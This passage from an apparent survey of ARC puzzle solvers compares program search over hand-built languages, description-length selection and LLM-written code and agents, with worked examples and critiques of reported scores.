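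At first, DreamCoder's invented puzzles were so complicated and ambiguous that even a person couldn't have solved them, and a network trained on them to guide the search was useless for real puzzles. Limiting the invented programs to three primitives fixed this, but it also meant that the network wasn't trained on longer programs.

Alford and colleagues consider DreamCoder's guidance too weak for ARC because the network predicts only once, before the search begins, and cannot respond to intermediate grids. Banburski and Alford also mention a puzzle that replaces eight colours with eight others. It needs eight separate steps, and no recurring piece would shorten the program much. BEN solved a similar puzzle without a guide or a library, by searching for each colour change separately.

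### Two hybrids from 2026

Recent systems combine much stronger LLMs with a fixed, hand-built language. In *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues (2026) studied 100 training puzzles and wrote a language of 22 patterns, such as filling the cavities of an object. Their system first divides each grid into objects, mostly with ordinary code. An LLM then checks each training pair for the patterns five times, and the system keeps the three found most often. If these form a complete program, the system can run it. Otherwise it passes them as a hint to another LLM, Grok-4, which generates the output grid.

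The researchers tested the parts separately on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Grok-4, one attempt at each grid | 15.0% |
| Several attempts, combined by majority vote for each cell | 17.5% |
| Hints, one attempt | 20.5% |
| Hints and majority vote | 24.4% |

The hints raised the score more than the voting did. But the hints required extra processing by other LLMs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the language. Combining the system with a separate solver that relies entirely on LLMs raised the score to 30.8%.

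This is only weak support for program search over a hand-built language. Grok-4 can ignore a hint or fill in a step that the 22 patterns lack, so the language no longer limits what the system can express. But the system can't check a hint exactly, because it can't run the hint on the training pairs. Das and colleagues also say that the patterns would not carry over unchanged to other tests. When they tried a similar method on a different set of visual analogies, they had to write new patterns.

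*Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (Dyachenko, 2026) keeps the search and the exact check. A small LLM, Qwen3.5-4B, describes a possible rule in words, chooses among 41 operations and writes programs of up to 20 steps. A genetic algorithm then mixes and alters these programs without further help from the LLM. The language's fixed format ensures that every altered program still runs. The search keeps two populations of 4,000 programs and seeds 40% of each from the LLM's proposals. It runs for up to 200 generations, or about 1.6 million programs per puzzle.

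The LLM's own programs solved 2 of 60 puzzles, and genetic search raised this to 6. Dyachenko also reports that searches that started from random programs solved none, but treats this only as supporting evidence because those runs were incomplete and their set-up changed during development. In three of these runs, the best programs matched 80%, 94% and 83% of the output cells without solving the puzzle, which is another sign that the share of matching cells is a poor guide.

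The search settings may also have put the random runs at a disadvantage. At the mutation rates given in the paper, a full run would change fewer than a thousand values across all 1.6 million programs. New programs would come almost entirely from recombining steps already in the starting population, so a run whose starting population lacked a necessary step would be very unlikely to find it.

It is also unclear which puzzles these were. Dyachenko describes them as the first 60 of the 120 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, ordered by identifier. The identifiers are eight-digit hexadecimal codes that appear to be random, so the first 60 should extend to about the middle of the range, near `80000000`. But the nine identifiers the paper lists, for puzzles where a program fitted every training pair, run only from `00576224` to `1190e5a7`, 7% of the way through the range. If the codes are spread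 evenly, the chance of all nine falling this low is less than one in ten million.

The first 60 puzzles in a set of 1,000 should end about 6% of the way through the range. The nine identifiers therefore suggest that the experiment used the ARC-AGI-2 training set, which has 1,000 puzzles, many of them from ARC-AGI-1. Comparing the identifiers with the published file lists would show whether it did.

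If so, comparing 6 of 60 with the 24.4% of Das and colleagues would be misleading, because 6 of 60 is not a score on ARC-AGI-2's evaluation puzzles. Training puzzles are generally easier, and the LLM may have learned from published solutions to the older ones. The increase from two to six would still be valid, because both figures come from the same puzzles. It would show that genetic search can repair some of a small LLM's programs, but it would provide little evidence of how well the method works on the puzzles that ARC-AGI-2's makers designed to resist program search.

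## Choosing among programs that fit the examples

A search can return several programs that reproduce every training pair of a puzzle. If these programs produce different grids for the test input, the solver has to choose among them, and it gets only two guesses. The third premise of the argument is that a computer can make this choice well.

### Why wrong programs fit

In the toy puzzle, the right rule uses `largest`, but a wrong rule that uses `tallest` also fits the training pairs. Suppose the designer extends the language with `topmost`, which keeps the object that reaches highest in the grid. In both training pairs the largest object touches the top row and the other object starts one row lower, so `topmost → recolour(red) → mirror` fits too. On the test input it keeps the magenta bar and produces the same wrong grid as `tallest`. Extending the language has made this puzzle easier to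 get wrong, because another wrong rule now fits the examples.

As a simplified example, suppose a language has one right way of choosing an object and 40 wrong ones, each training input contains two objects, and a wrong criterion picks the right object half the time. About 10 of the 40 will then fit two training pairs, and 5 will fit three. In general, with *k* wrong criteria, *m* objects per grid and *n* pairs, about *k*/*m^n* wrong rules will fit. Doubling the vocabulary doubles that number, and a solver can't get more pairs to reduce it. Real criteria also agree more often than this calculation assumes, since big objects, for example, tend to be tall.

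In a language with conditionals, such as Hodel's, someone could fit the training examples of any puzzle perfectly by writing a program that recognises each training input and returns its stored output. That program would be useless on the test input.

### Short programs as probable programs

The usual remedy is to favour short programs. A program that stores the training outputs cell by cell is long. A short program cannot store them, so if it fits the examples, it has probably captured some regularity. There are also few short programs, so it is less likely that one of them fits by luck.

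Bayesian statistics makes this precise. The solver first gives every program a prior probability, which halves with each extra bit of length:

```
prior probability of a program = 2^(-length in bits)
```

It then multiplies this by the probability that the program would have produced the training outputs, which is one if the program fits and zero if it doesn't fit. The examples therefore eliminate the programs that fail and leave the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. If two programs fit and one is four bits shorter, the shorter one is 2^4 = 16 times as probable.

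In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff applied such a prior to every program that a general-purpose computer could run. He proved that the resulting predictions approach the truth for any sequence that a program can generate. But no computer can carry out the full calculation, and the guarantee applies to long sequences, whereas an ARC puzzle has only a few examples.

The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which DreamCoder applies to its library, is a practical relative of this idea. It also covers programs that fit only partly, by adding the cost of correcting their mistakes:

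```
total length = length of the program
             + length of the corrections that turn its outputs into the right ones
```

For the toy puzzle, choosing one of 14 moves takes log2(14) = 3.8 bits, so three steps take 11.4. The two training outputs have 40 cells between them. Correcting a cell means giving its position (5.3 bits) and choosing one of the nine other colours (3.2 bits), or 8.5 bits in all. The program `mirror → recolour(red)` gets three cells wrong because it keeps the small blue objects. Ignoring the few bits that mark where the program and the corrections end, the comparison is:

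| Explanation of the training outputs | Program | Corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program, every cell written out | 0 bits | 132.9 bits | 132.9 bits |
| `mirror → recolour(red)` | 7.6 bits | 25.5 bits | 33.1 bits |
| `largest → recolour(red) → mirror` | 11.4 bits | 0 bits | 11.4 bits |

The third step adds 3.8 bits but saves 25.5, so it is worth including. But the version with `tallest` also takes 11.4 bits, as does the version with `topmost` if the language is the same size, so length alone can't separate the right rule from these wrong ones.

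### Whose length?

A designer can break the tie by giving some primitives shorter codes. If `largest` accounts for an eighth of the steps in known solutions and `tallest` for a thirty-second, their efficient codes take three and five bits. The right program, which uses `largest`, is then two bits shorter and four times as probable. This works only if solutions to new puzzles use the primitives about as often as the known solutions do.

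The choice of primitives can just as easily favour the wrong rule. Suppose the designer had replaced `largest` with two operations, one to sort objects by size and one to take the first. With 15 operations in the language, the extra step would add 3.9 bits to the right rule's length, so the prior would make `tallest` 15 times as probable as the right rule for the same puzzle.

The designer's choice of language can outweigh everything in the examples of an ARC puzzle, where competing rules may be only a few bits apart. Theorists usually answer that the choice matters little in the long run, because any general-purpose language can imitate any other with a translator program. The shortest descriptions of the same data in two languages therefore differ in length by at most the length of the translator, however much data there is. A difference of a few thousand bits hardly matters when there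 are millions of observations.

Chollet further objected in 2019 that the shortest program that fits the examples contains only what they require, and may leave out something that a new case will need. In his example, −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if above zero", but it fails if the next number is −0.1 and its label is "true". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets −0.1 right.

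Chollet built this into his formal measure of intelligence. A task's generalization difficulty is the share of the right program that still has to be specified once the shortest fitting program is known. If the two programs are the same, the difficulty is zero. Chollet constructed his example to make the point, so it can't show how often the shortest fitting program fails in practice. Finding that out requires looking at solvers that choose programs by length.

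### Ferré's search for the most compact description

Ferré built an ARC solver around description length. His 2021 prototype solved 29 of the 400 public training puzzles and 6 of the 400 evaluation puzzles. Two years later he presented a stronger version in *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models*.

The system looks for a pair of templates, one for the input grids and one for the outputs, rather than a chain of transformations. In one training puzzle, each input shows a small square on top of a larger one, against a black background. The output is a copy of the larger square and its contents, with the two colours swapped. The input template describes two solid rectangles, one on top of the other, on black, with blanks for the size of the grid and for the size, colour and position of each rectangle. The output template uses the values that fill those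 blanks. For example, the output grid has the size of the lower rectangle and the colour of the upper one.

Ferré counts the bits needed for the templates and for both grids in every pair, so the system has to describe the inputs as well as predict the outputs. For this puzzle, the input template takes 71.4 bits and the output template 97.3. Filling in the blanks for one input takes another 78.5 bits on average. Writing out the first input, a 12-by-13 grid, cell by cell would take 518 bits. The outputs need no further bits because the templates and the input determine them completely, which is the system's test for a fitting model.

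With only three examples, a useful detail may take more bits to state than it saves. A detail that takes 20 bits to state and saves three bits per example saves only 9 bits in total, so it isn't worth including. Ferré therefore counts each example ten times, which raises the saving to 90 bits. He chose such settings using the training puzzles, so the balance between simplicity and fit is partly his own judgement.

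Description length also guides the search. The system begins with two empty templates that match any grid. At each step, it considers possible refinements and keeps the one that shortens the total description length most, stopping when no refinement shortens it further. The puzzle with the squares took twelve refinements. On a scale where the starting length is 2, the first two refinements reduced it to 0.27 and the other ten to 0.02.

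Ferré's measure can reward progress that a count of matching cells would miss. Identifying a rectangle in the input shortens the input's description, even before the search has found a use for the rectangle. On the training puzzles, the search averaged 19 refinements within a minute and sometimes reached 57. Wind's solver stopped at four steps, although one of its steps usually does much more than one refinement.

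However, a compact description of the inputs can be too specific. If every training input is 10 cells high, putting "height 10" in the template saves bits, but the model then fails on a test input that is 12 cells high. Ferré added a final stage that removes such details from the input template as long as the predictions for the training outputs stay correct. Chollet had the opposite concern, that the most compressed description of past data would leave out information needed for new cases.

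The results allow a direct check of how often a fitting model is right:

| | Models that fit all training pairs | Of these, right on the test input |
|---|---|---|
| Training puzzles | 102 | 94 (92%) |
| Public evaluation puzzles | 32 | 23 (72%) |

Without the final stage, 91 of the 102 models would have been right. The failures include puzzles with one object in every training input but several in the test input, and puzzles whose training inputs shared a misleading feature. With three guesses, the system solved 96 training puzzles, 90 of them on the first guess. It solved two of the 100 hidden puzzles in a 2022 contest, and the winner solved six.

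By these figures, the principle works well but the solver performs poorly. The solver failed nine evaluation puzzles because it chose the wrong model, and 368 because it had no fitting model to choose. The language had only 30 primitives, so it probably could not express solutions to many of those 368.

When the search is stronger, more of the difficulty lies in choosing among the programs that fit, particularly on puzzles that combine several rules. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues' system found a fitting program for 106 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but solved at most 81 of them. It therefore chose the wrong program for at least 25 puzzles, compared with 14 for which it found no fitting program. Dyachenko's search found fitting programs for nine puzzles and chose the wrong one for three.

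A system can also use compression without a hand-built language. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) describes CompressARC, which avoids the enormous space of programs by using a small neural network as the compressor. It trains the network from scratch on only the puzzle it has to solve. CompressARC solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles and, according to ARC Prize, scored about 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

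### AlexNot

Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, set out to see how far a system can get on ARC-AGI-2 with no neural network at all. Their system, AlexNot, has three main parts, which match the three phrases of the title:

- A score measures how well a program compresses the examples. It combines the program's errors with its complexity, so a program improves by making fewer mistakes or by becoming simpler.
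- An evolutionary search maintains many candidate programs, varies them and keeps the better ones.
- Hand-written pattern detectors, based on core knowledge, steer the search. A detector for symmetry, for instance, could suggest mirroring when one half of an output reflects the other.

The detectors do the job of the neural guide in DeepCoder or GridCoder. They need no training data, and a person can read them, but someone has to think of each pattern in advance. AlexNot also keeps a range of human-readable programs, weighted roughly by probability, which shows whether one is clearly the most probable or several are close.

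AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, equivalent to 16 of the 120 puzzles. It used about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, which Case and Danger price at $0.000035. They consider the score comparable to the top three private scores of the 2025 competition, at less than a five-thousandth of the cost. With so few puzzles, the score is compatible with a true success rate between about 8% and 21%.

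The comparison is also between a score on public puzzles and one on private puzzles. Imbue (2026), an AI company with its own ARC solver, notes that even public and semi-private scores are not fully comparable. This matters especially for a hand-built system, whose designers can study the public puzzles first, as Wind did. Even allowing for this, 13.33% is far above the 1.6% that Wind's solver scored on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set, and it shows that not every search over a hand-built language fails on these puzzles. The scores can't isolate the effect of choosing programs by compression, because the two systems also differ in their primitives and search.

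A combination of AlexNot and NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 competition, scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, which uses hidden puzzles. AlexNot can attempt all 240 semi-private and private puzzles in under five minutes on the competition's hardware, which leaves nearly all of the allotted time for NVARC. This requires running at least 24 processor cores at once, because each puzzle takes 30 seconds of processor time, or two hours for the full set.

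NVARC had won the previous year with 24.03%, which *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives as that year's top private score. The 7.5-point gap would amount to nine puzzles out of 120. However, the live leaderboard uses the semi-private set, and only the final ranking uses the private one (Lemes de Oliveira, Bobokhonov et al., 2026, *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*). If the 31.53% is a live score, some of the gap may be due to easier puzzles, and AlexNot's real contribution could be smaller. Both scores are far below the 87.22% that Frieder's language-model agents achieved.

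Case and Danger present AlexNot as a proof of concept for adding more symbolic reasoning to AI, on the grounds that it is cheap, readable and able to learn from little data. They don't recommend a return to systems without neural networks.

They also applied the method outside ARC. AlexNot-ODE looks for differential equations, which give the rate at which something changes in terms of its current state. Its data are short, noisy series of measurements, so no sensible equation fits exactly, and a solver that accepted only perfect fits would reject the right one. The two-part code allows for inexact fits by also encoding corrections to the predicted numbers. For a growing population, the simplest equation makes growth proportional to the number of animals. A second term for crowding takes extra bits to encode, so it is worth adding only if it shortens the corrections by more than that. With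 very noisy data it may not, and the method then chooses the simpler equation.

Case and Danger report that AlexNot-ODE rediscovered equations from physics, the life sciences and business. This is evidence that selection by compression can work outside coloured grids. But recovering known equations is an easier test than finding new ones, because the designers can be confident that a short answer exists in familiar terms.

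### Voting, inspection and altered examples

A solver can also run every fitting program on the test input and choose the most common output grid. In the original toy language, this vote is a tie, because the 12 fitting programs of three steps split evenly between `largest` and `tallest`. The 264 fitting programs of four steps also split evenly. After the designer adds `topmost`, the wrong grid wins by 12 votes to 6 among the three-step programs. The vote partly measures how many ways each rule can be written in the language, so it depends on the designer's choices, as program length does.

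The second guess is correct here if the solver submits the two most popular grids, rather than the outputs of the two most popular programs, which might be the same grid. Imbue's solver similarly submits its two best-scoring distinct outputs.

Another option is to examine the reasoning behind an answer, as Gulwani's team did when they read the program that counted slashes. Newer systems use language models for this. In Frieder's system, a "refiner" inspects the programs other agents wrote and revises the candidate outputs. Land uses a model to judge the reasoning traces behind competing answers. A language model can recognise that one rule is more natural than another of the same length, which counting primitives cannot show.

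A solver can also rule out programs by altering the examples. Rotating both grids of a pair by a quarter turn gives a new pair, and a rule about size should still pick the same object. In the first toy pair, the green and blue objects are equally tall after the turn, so `tallest` no longer singles out the right one, while `largest` still does. The last step has to change from `mirror` to `flip`, because the turn also rotates the direction of the reflection. Swapping colours throughout a puzzle would expose a rule that depends on a particular colour by accident. Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues use altered views of a puzzle in a neural system that treats grids as sequences.

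The check assumes that the intended rule doesn't depend on direction or colour, but sometimes it does. If the rule is that objects fall to the bottom of the grid, rotating the examples makes the objects fall sideways, and a solver that required the same rule in every orientation would reject the right program.

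## Language models that write ordinary code instead

A solver can check programs written in any language against the training pairs, not only programs in a language made for ARC. Large language models (LLMs) can write Python, so nobody has to choose primitives for the puzzles in advance. Listing Python programs in order was hopeless because almost none of them have anything to do with grids, but an LLM trained on human code rarely writes such useless programs.

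### What replaces the hand-built parts

*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes a typical loop:

1. The LLM describes a possible rule in words and writes a Python function that turns an input grid into an output grid.
2. The computer runs the function on every training input and counts the outputs that match exactly.
3. If the function crashes or gives wrong outputs, the LLM can submit a revised one, with a note on what it changed.
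4. The computer ranks the functions by their scores, merges those that give the same grid for the test input, and submits the best of what remains.

For the toy puzzle, the LLM might write this function:

```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.ndimage import label

def transform(grid):
    g = np.array(grid)
    groups, count = label(g > 0)                  # number the objects
    sizes = [(groups == i).sum() for i in range(1, count + 1)]
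    biggest = 1 + int(np.argmax(sizes))
    result = np.where(groups == biggest, 2, 0)    # paint the largest red
    return np.fliplr(result).tolist()             # swap left and right
```

The function gives the right grid for both training pairs and for the test input. Two of its operations come from general scientific libraries: `label` numbers the groups of touching cells, and `fliplr` mirrors a grid. As written, the function would join touching cells of different colours into one object, whereas the toy language would keep them apart. The designer of the toy language had to choose one rule for all puzzles, but the LLM can change the rule for each puzzle by editing a line or two.

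If the first version of the program leaves out the mirroring, a search that scores programs by matching cells would register almost no progress. An LLM receives the wrong grids along with the right ones and may recognise that they are mirror images of each other.

| Part of the solver | With a hand-built language | With an LLM that writes Python |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | primitives chosen for ARC | Python, its libraries and any function the LLM defines |
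| Source of candidates | systematic enumeration | sampling from the LLM |
| Preferences among programs | the designer's primitives and code lengths | habits learned from human code |
| Response to a failed program | try the next one | revise it in light of its mistakes |
| Test | run it on the training pairs | run it on the training pairs |

A solver that writes Python still uses operations that people chose. The library that contains `label` also has a function for filling holes, written for image processing, which would solve most of the green outline puzzle. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues had to add such an operation to their language. The people who wrote Python's libraries, however, weren't thinking of ARC, and they wrote so many functions that a blind search could make little use of them.

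Replacing enumeration and a DSL with an LLM also has drawbacks. An LLM can write the same wrong program hundreds of times and never write the right one, whereas an enumerator eventually reaches every program up to a given length. A designer can inspect and change the code lengths in a DSL, but an LLM's biases toward certain programs are hard to read from its weights.

### From thousands of samples to learning from failures

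In 2024 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had OpenAI's GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle and used the puzzle's examples to choose among them. He reached 43% on the ARC-AGI-1 leaderboard for systems with internet access. Jeremy Berman then raised the record to 53.6%. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes his evolutionary search, in which Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5 wrote at most 500 functions per puzzle. Berman asked for functions instead of grids because a computer can check a function by running it on the examples.

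Berman ranked the functions first by how many training pairs they reproduced, then by how many cells they matched in the other pairs. The best became "parents", which the LLM revised to produce the next generation. Picking only the top scorers can lose a useful idea. If thirty functions solve the first two pairs and one solves only the third, the top ten will all lack what the third pair requires. So in part of the search, Berman showed the LLM several parents at once, with each pair solved by at least one of them, so that it could combine them.

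To test whether revision helped, Berman gave the LLM 200 attempts at each of 60 training puzzles. It solved 42 with independent attempts and 45 with four generations of 50, a difference that could easily be chance. However, the independent attempts often produced functions that were wrong in only one or two cells, and revision helped most in those cases. The share of matching cells is a poor guide for a blind search, but it can identify programs that an LLM can repair.

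In both systems, the LLM itself did not change as it attempted more puzzles. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) introduced SOAR, a system that trains the LLM on its own attempts. The main obstacle is that most attempts fail, which leaves few correct programs to learn from. SOAR gets around this with a method Butt and colleagues had used in CodeIt, which treats a failed program as a correct solution to a different puzzle, one whose outputs are whatever the program produced. For example, if the LLM leaves out the mirroring step in the toy puzzle, its program still correctly solves the puzzle "keep the largest object and colour it red".

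For each of the 400 public training puzzles, SOAR generates 6,000 programs, half of them new and half revisions of earlier ones. To train the model to write programs, it selects up to 50 per puzzle, 25 of the best and 25 of the worst for variety. It uses successful repairs to train the model to revise programs. After four rounds on the training puzzles, SOAR does two more on the evaluation puzzles, where it can't use the answers and so judges programs only by each puzzle's training pairs.

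Pourcel and colleagues tested five LLMs on the 400 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Three of them show the pattern:

| Model | One program | 6,000 programs | 3,000 programs and 3,000 revisions | The same, after SOAR's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 1.0% | 5.6% | 14.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters | 1.5% | 12.9% | 25.3% | 44.4% |
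| Mistral Large 2 | 2.5% | 19.8% | 26.3% | 45.5% |

The first two columns show that the LLM's chance of writing a correct program varies widely between puzzles. If the smallest model had a 1% chance on every puzzle, 6,000 attempts at each would almost certainly produce a correct program for all 400, but it solved fewer than 6% of them. Some correct programs must have lost the vote that picks the final answers, but for most puzzles the chance of writing one was probably close to zero. GridCoder had the same limit, and more sampling helps little. Training raises these chances, which is why the scores in the last column are so much higher.

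Pooling the programs of all five models raised SOAR's score to 52%, or 208 puzzles. The right grid was among the candidates for 229 puzzles, but SOAR failed to select it for 21 of them. Its smallest model alone solved 145, compared with 59 for CodeIt, which used Hodel's language. Pourcel and colleagues dropped the hand-built language, but they also used larger LLMs and added the revision step, so the gap doesn't show how much Python contributed.

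ARC Prize called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop". The start-up Poetiq, for example, built a loop of proposals, feedback and revisions around other companies' LLMs without retraining them.

### Rules in English

Berman's next system kept the evolutionary search but replaced Python programs with instructions in plain English. Berman explains in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* that the rules of ARC-AGI-2 are often too complex to express neatly in code, which becomes long and breaks easily. For each puzzle, Grok-4, an LLM from xAI, wrote 30 sets of instructions, revised the best five separately, then wrote five new sets that combined the strengths of the best so far. The search stopped early if a set reproduced every training pair.

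A computer can't run English instructions, so other copies of Grok-4 followed them on each training input and drew the output. This makes the check less reliable, because a copy can misread a good instruction or reach the right grid despite a bad one. The same problem arose with the builders in Acquaviva and colleagues' game. Testing with an LLM also takes more compute than running code, so Berman tried at most 40 sets of instructions per puzzle in 2025, compared with 500 Python functions in 2024.

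The English version scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1, at $8.42 per puzzle, and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, where the previous best was 25%. Both scores were records, but Berman had also switched to a much stronger LLM, Grok-4, when he switched from Python to English. Testing his explanation would require running Grok-4 in the same search with Python, and he gives no score for that.

### Coding agents on the grid puzzles

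Later results suggest that Python itself was not the limit. Many systems in 2026 are coding agents, in which an LLM writes and runs files in a folder on a computer, looks at the results and decides what to do next. The agent can print an intermediate grid, test whether its idea of an object is right, or write a small throwaway tool for one puzzle. By contrast, Berman's 2024 loop allowed only whole functions and comments on their outputs.

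Frieder uses several such agents for ARC-AGI-2. Each builds and tests a program for the rule in a separate workspace, so one agent's mistaken idea doesn't influence the others. The refiner then reads the programs and can revise the answers. The system ran offline on four modest graphics processors and had twelve hours for the whole test. To fit an LLM with 176 billion parameters on those processors, Frieder removed some of its parts and stored most of the remaining weights in three bits each. The system scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard, which used hidden puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Berman had found that benchmark too complex for Python ten months after his first record.

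It is hard to say how much of this score comes from writing programs. Frieder credits many design and training choices together, including reinforcement learning, and says no single one explains the result. A submitted grid also may not be the exact output of a program that passed the check, because the refiner makes revisions.

In Land's ARC-AGI-2 solver, code is one source of candidate answers. The LLM sometimes writes and tests a program over many steps, and sometimes writes it in one attempt without seeing it run. OpenAI's models can't use the first method on ARC Prize's semi-private tests, because the setting that prevents OpenAI from storing the puzzles also turns off the tools for running code. Keeping the puzzles secret can therefore prevent a model from getting the feedback that makes program writing effective.

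### Writing the rules of a game

In ARC-AGI-3, a player has to generate its own examples by acting to find out what the actions do, and every action counts against the score. A program that predicts the next screen from the current one and an action would let the player test plans without using any actions.

The Schema harness is built on this idea. A harness is the software around an LLM that controls what it receives, which tools it has and what it remembers. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the LLM first decides which coloured cells represent objects, which properties matter and how the objects are related. The LLM then writes a program to predict how an action changes them, tests the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to search for a plan. When the real game doesn't match the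 program's prediction, the LLM has a new example to explain.

Each past action gives a training pair like those in the grid puzzles, with the screen before and the action as input and the screen after as output. A program that reproduces every output fits the training data, but it can still be wrong about parts of the game the player hasn't reached.

Schema scored 98.98% on the 25 public games with two of Anthropic's Claude models, and 95.35% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13.33% on the same games without Schema. Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80, using another model or more computation, and kept the better score. These reruns raise the average somewhat, but can't account for a rise from 13% to 95%.

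Tufa Labs used code more loosely in "The Duck", which won the first milestone prize of the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition. A small open model, Qwen 3.6 with 27 billion parameters, plays each game from a live Python session. The game state appears as Python variables, and the model can inspect them, write helper functions, take actions and check what changed. It can view the board as a picture or a grid of symbols and zoom in on a region. The harness continually deletes the oldest messages so that the conversation always fits in the model's context window.

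According to ARC Prize, the team found that the model played worse with hand-crafted tools than when it was left to improvise. The team attributed its gains to better base models and the use of images. The second- and third-placed entries wrote no code and had a model choose actions from pictures of the board. Those entries used a different model from the team's, so the ranking doesn't show that writing code caused the difference in results.

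### Does the agent need a program?

Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, ran a more controlled test. He built four versions of one agent, each with an extra requirement:

- The textual version describes the game's rules in words.
- The executable version must also maintain a program that simulates the game.
- The simplification version also gets regular prompts to replace special cases in the program with general rules.
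- The verification version must also reproduce every recorded screen exactly, and gets templates and checking programs for this.

All four could write and run Python whenever they liked. They played the 25 public games once in each of four settings, with two OpenAI models and two levels of reasoning effort:

| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
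| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| Average | 51.5 | 49.8 | 53.8 | 58.3 |

Requiring the agent to maintain a program didn't help by itself. The executable version did worse than the textual one in three of the four settings, perhaps because maintaining a simulator took effort away from playing. The version with exact checking did best in all four, though it used about two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that an LLM reads and writes) as the textual version. The simplification prompts, a rough substitute for minimum description length, helped in every setting except the weakest, where the agent may have been simplifying a theory that wasn't yet correct.

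Using a better model at higher effort made a larger difference than the choice among the four versions. Their average score rose from 34 in the weakest setting to 73 in the strongest. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the textual version finished every level and scored 96.0, while the verification version scored 98.8 but used more than three times as many tokens. Single runs vary a lot, so the smaller differences may not be real. In one game, the verification version scored 4.8 with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort but 85.9 at the lower effort.

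Other agents have also mastered the public games without an explicit simulator. *VISTA* (He, 2026) stores every past screen as an image that the model can look up again, which raised Claude Opus 5's score from 40.68 to 100. NVIDIA (2026) also reached 100% with Opus 5. It considered having its agent build a program of each game, as an agent called Tycho does, but followed VISTA's more direct approach because it wanted a general-purpose system with no ARC-specific component. Tycho also scored 100%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

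When both approaches reach the maximum score, they can still be compared by token use. The developers of Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit from Amazon Web Services for building agents, cite research in which an agent that kept its history in an external log used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens than Schema and a similar harness, with comparable scores. Their own agent, which used this method, still wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games. So agents that don't maintain a model of the game in code may still write a lot of code for other purposes.

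The public games are also easier than the hidden ones, and recent models may have been trained on them. On the competition's public leaderboard, which uses hidden games, Frieder's agents scored 75.56%. They tested ideas with short sequences of actions and used both words and code to keep files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the final ranking with 72.56%.

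### Does this support the original proposal?

These systems do much of what Chollet sketched in 2019. They generate explicit programs, run them on the examples, reject the ones that fail and choose among the rest. They also fit his 2024 restatement, in which a model trained on experience suggests which programs to try. Rodionov's results give this approach some direct support, since the version with the strictest check always did best. Anyone who mainly wanted machines to reason by writing rules and testing them can reasonably count the coding agents as a success.

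But Chollet also thought that building a human-like DSL was critical, and these systems don't use one. SOAR's developers didn't have to define in advance what counts as an object, and Frieder's agents can define objects anew for each puzzle. These systems also don't search through programs systematically. SOAR's best single model solved 182 of the public evaluation puzzles with 6,000 programs per puzzle, while Wind's solver, which can test far more programs, solved 160.

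A defender of hand-built languages could reply that the LLM still depends on designers' work, which is now just harder to see. People wrote the code it learned from, and that code is full of loops, sorting, symmetry and ways to label regions. On this view, the LLM has learned a very large hand-built vocabulary, along with the habits of the people who used it. That is a fair description, but it gives up the proposal's practical claim that a small team could write down the right primitives, because the LLM's knowledge comes from millions of programmers who were working on other things.

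The stronger argument for a DSL is that it needs very little computing, as Case and Danger's AlexNot shows. AlexNot scored far lower than Frieder's agents, but the two systems differ in almost every respect, so the gap can't be attributed to the hand-built language.

### Comparing Python with a DSL

A fair comparison would give one LLM the same new puzzles and the same number of attempts under three conditions: only a DSL, only Python, and Python with the DSL's operations as an optional library. If the DSL did worst and the library added nothing, hand-chosen primitives would be of little use to that LLM. If the DSL did worst but the library helped, the primitives would be useful, but restricting the LLM to them would be harmful. Equal scores in all three conditions would suggest that performance depends mostly on the LLM, which can write its solutions in whichever language it is given.

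LLMs are trained on far more Python than code in any ARC language, which complicates this comparison. A fourth condition could use a general-purpose language that is rare in the training data. If the LLM also did badly in that language, its trouble with the DSL might come from a lack of training data rather than the choice of primitives.

Existing experiments cover parts of this design. LeGris and colleagues restricted Gemini 3.1 Pro to Hodel's language and still got correct programs for most of the evaluation puzzles, so an unfamiliar language isn't much of an obstacle for a strong LLM. They didn't run the same test in Python, and they picked out the correct programs using the known answers, which a solver wouldn't have.

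Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues ran the same system with Python and with their DSL, and the Python runs solved nine puzzles that the DSL runs had not. But additional DSL runs would probably have solved a few more puzzles too. To show that Python itself helped, they would have to compare those nine puzzles with the gain from an equal number of additional DSL runs.

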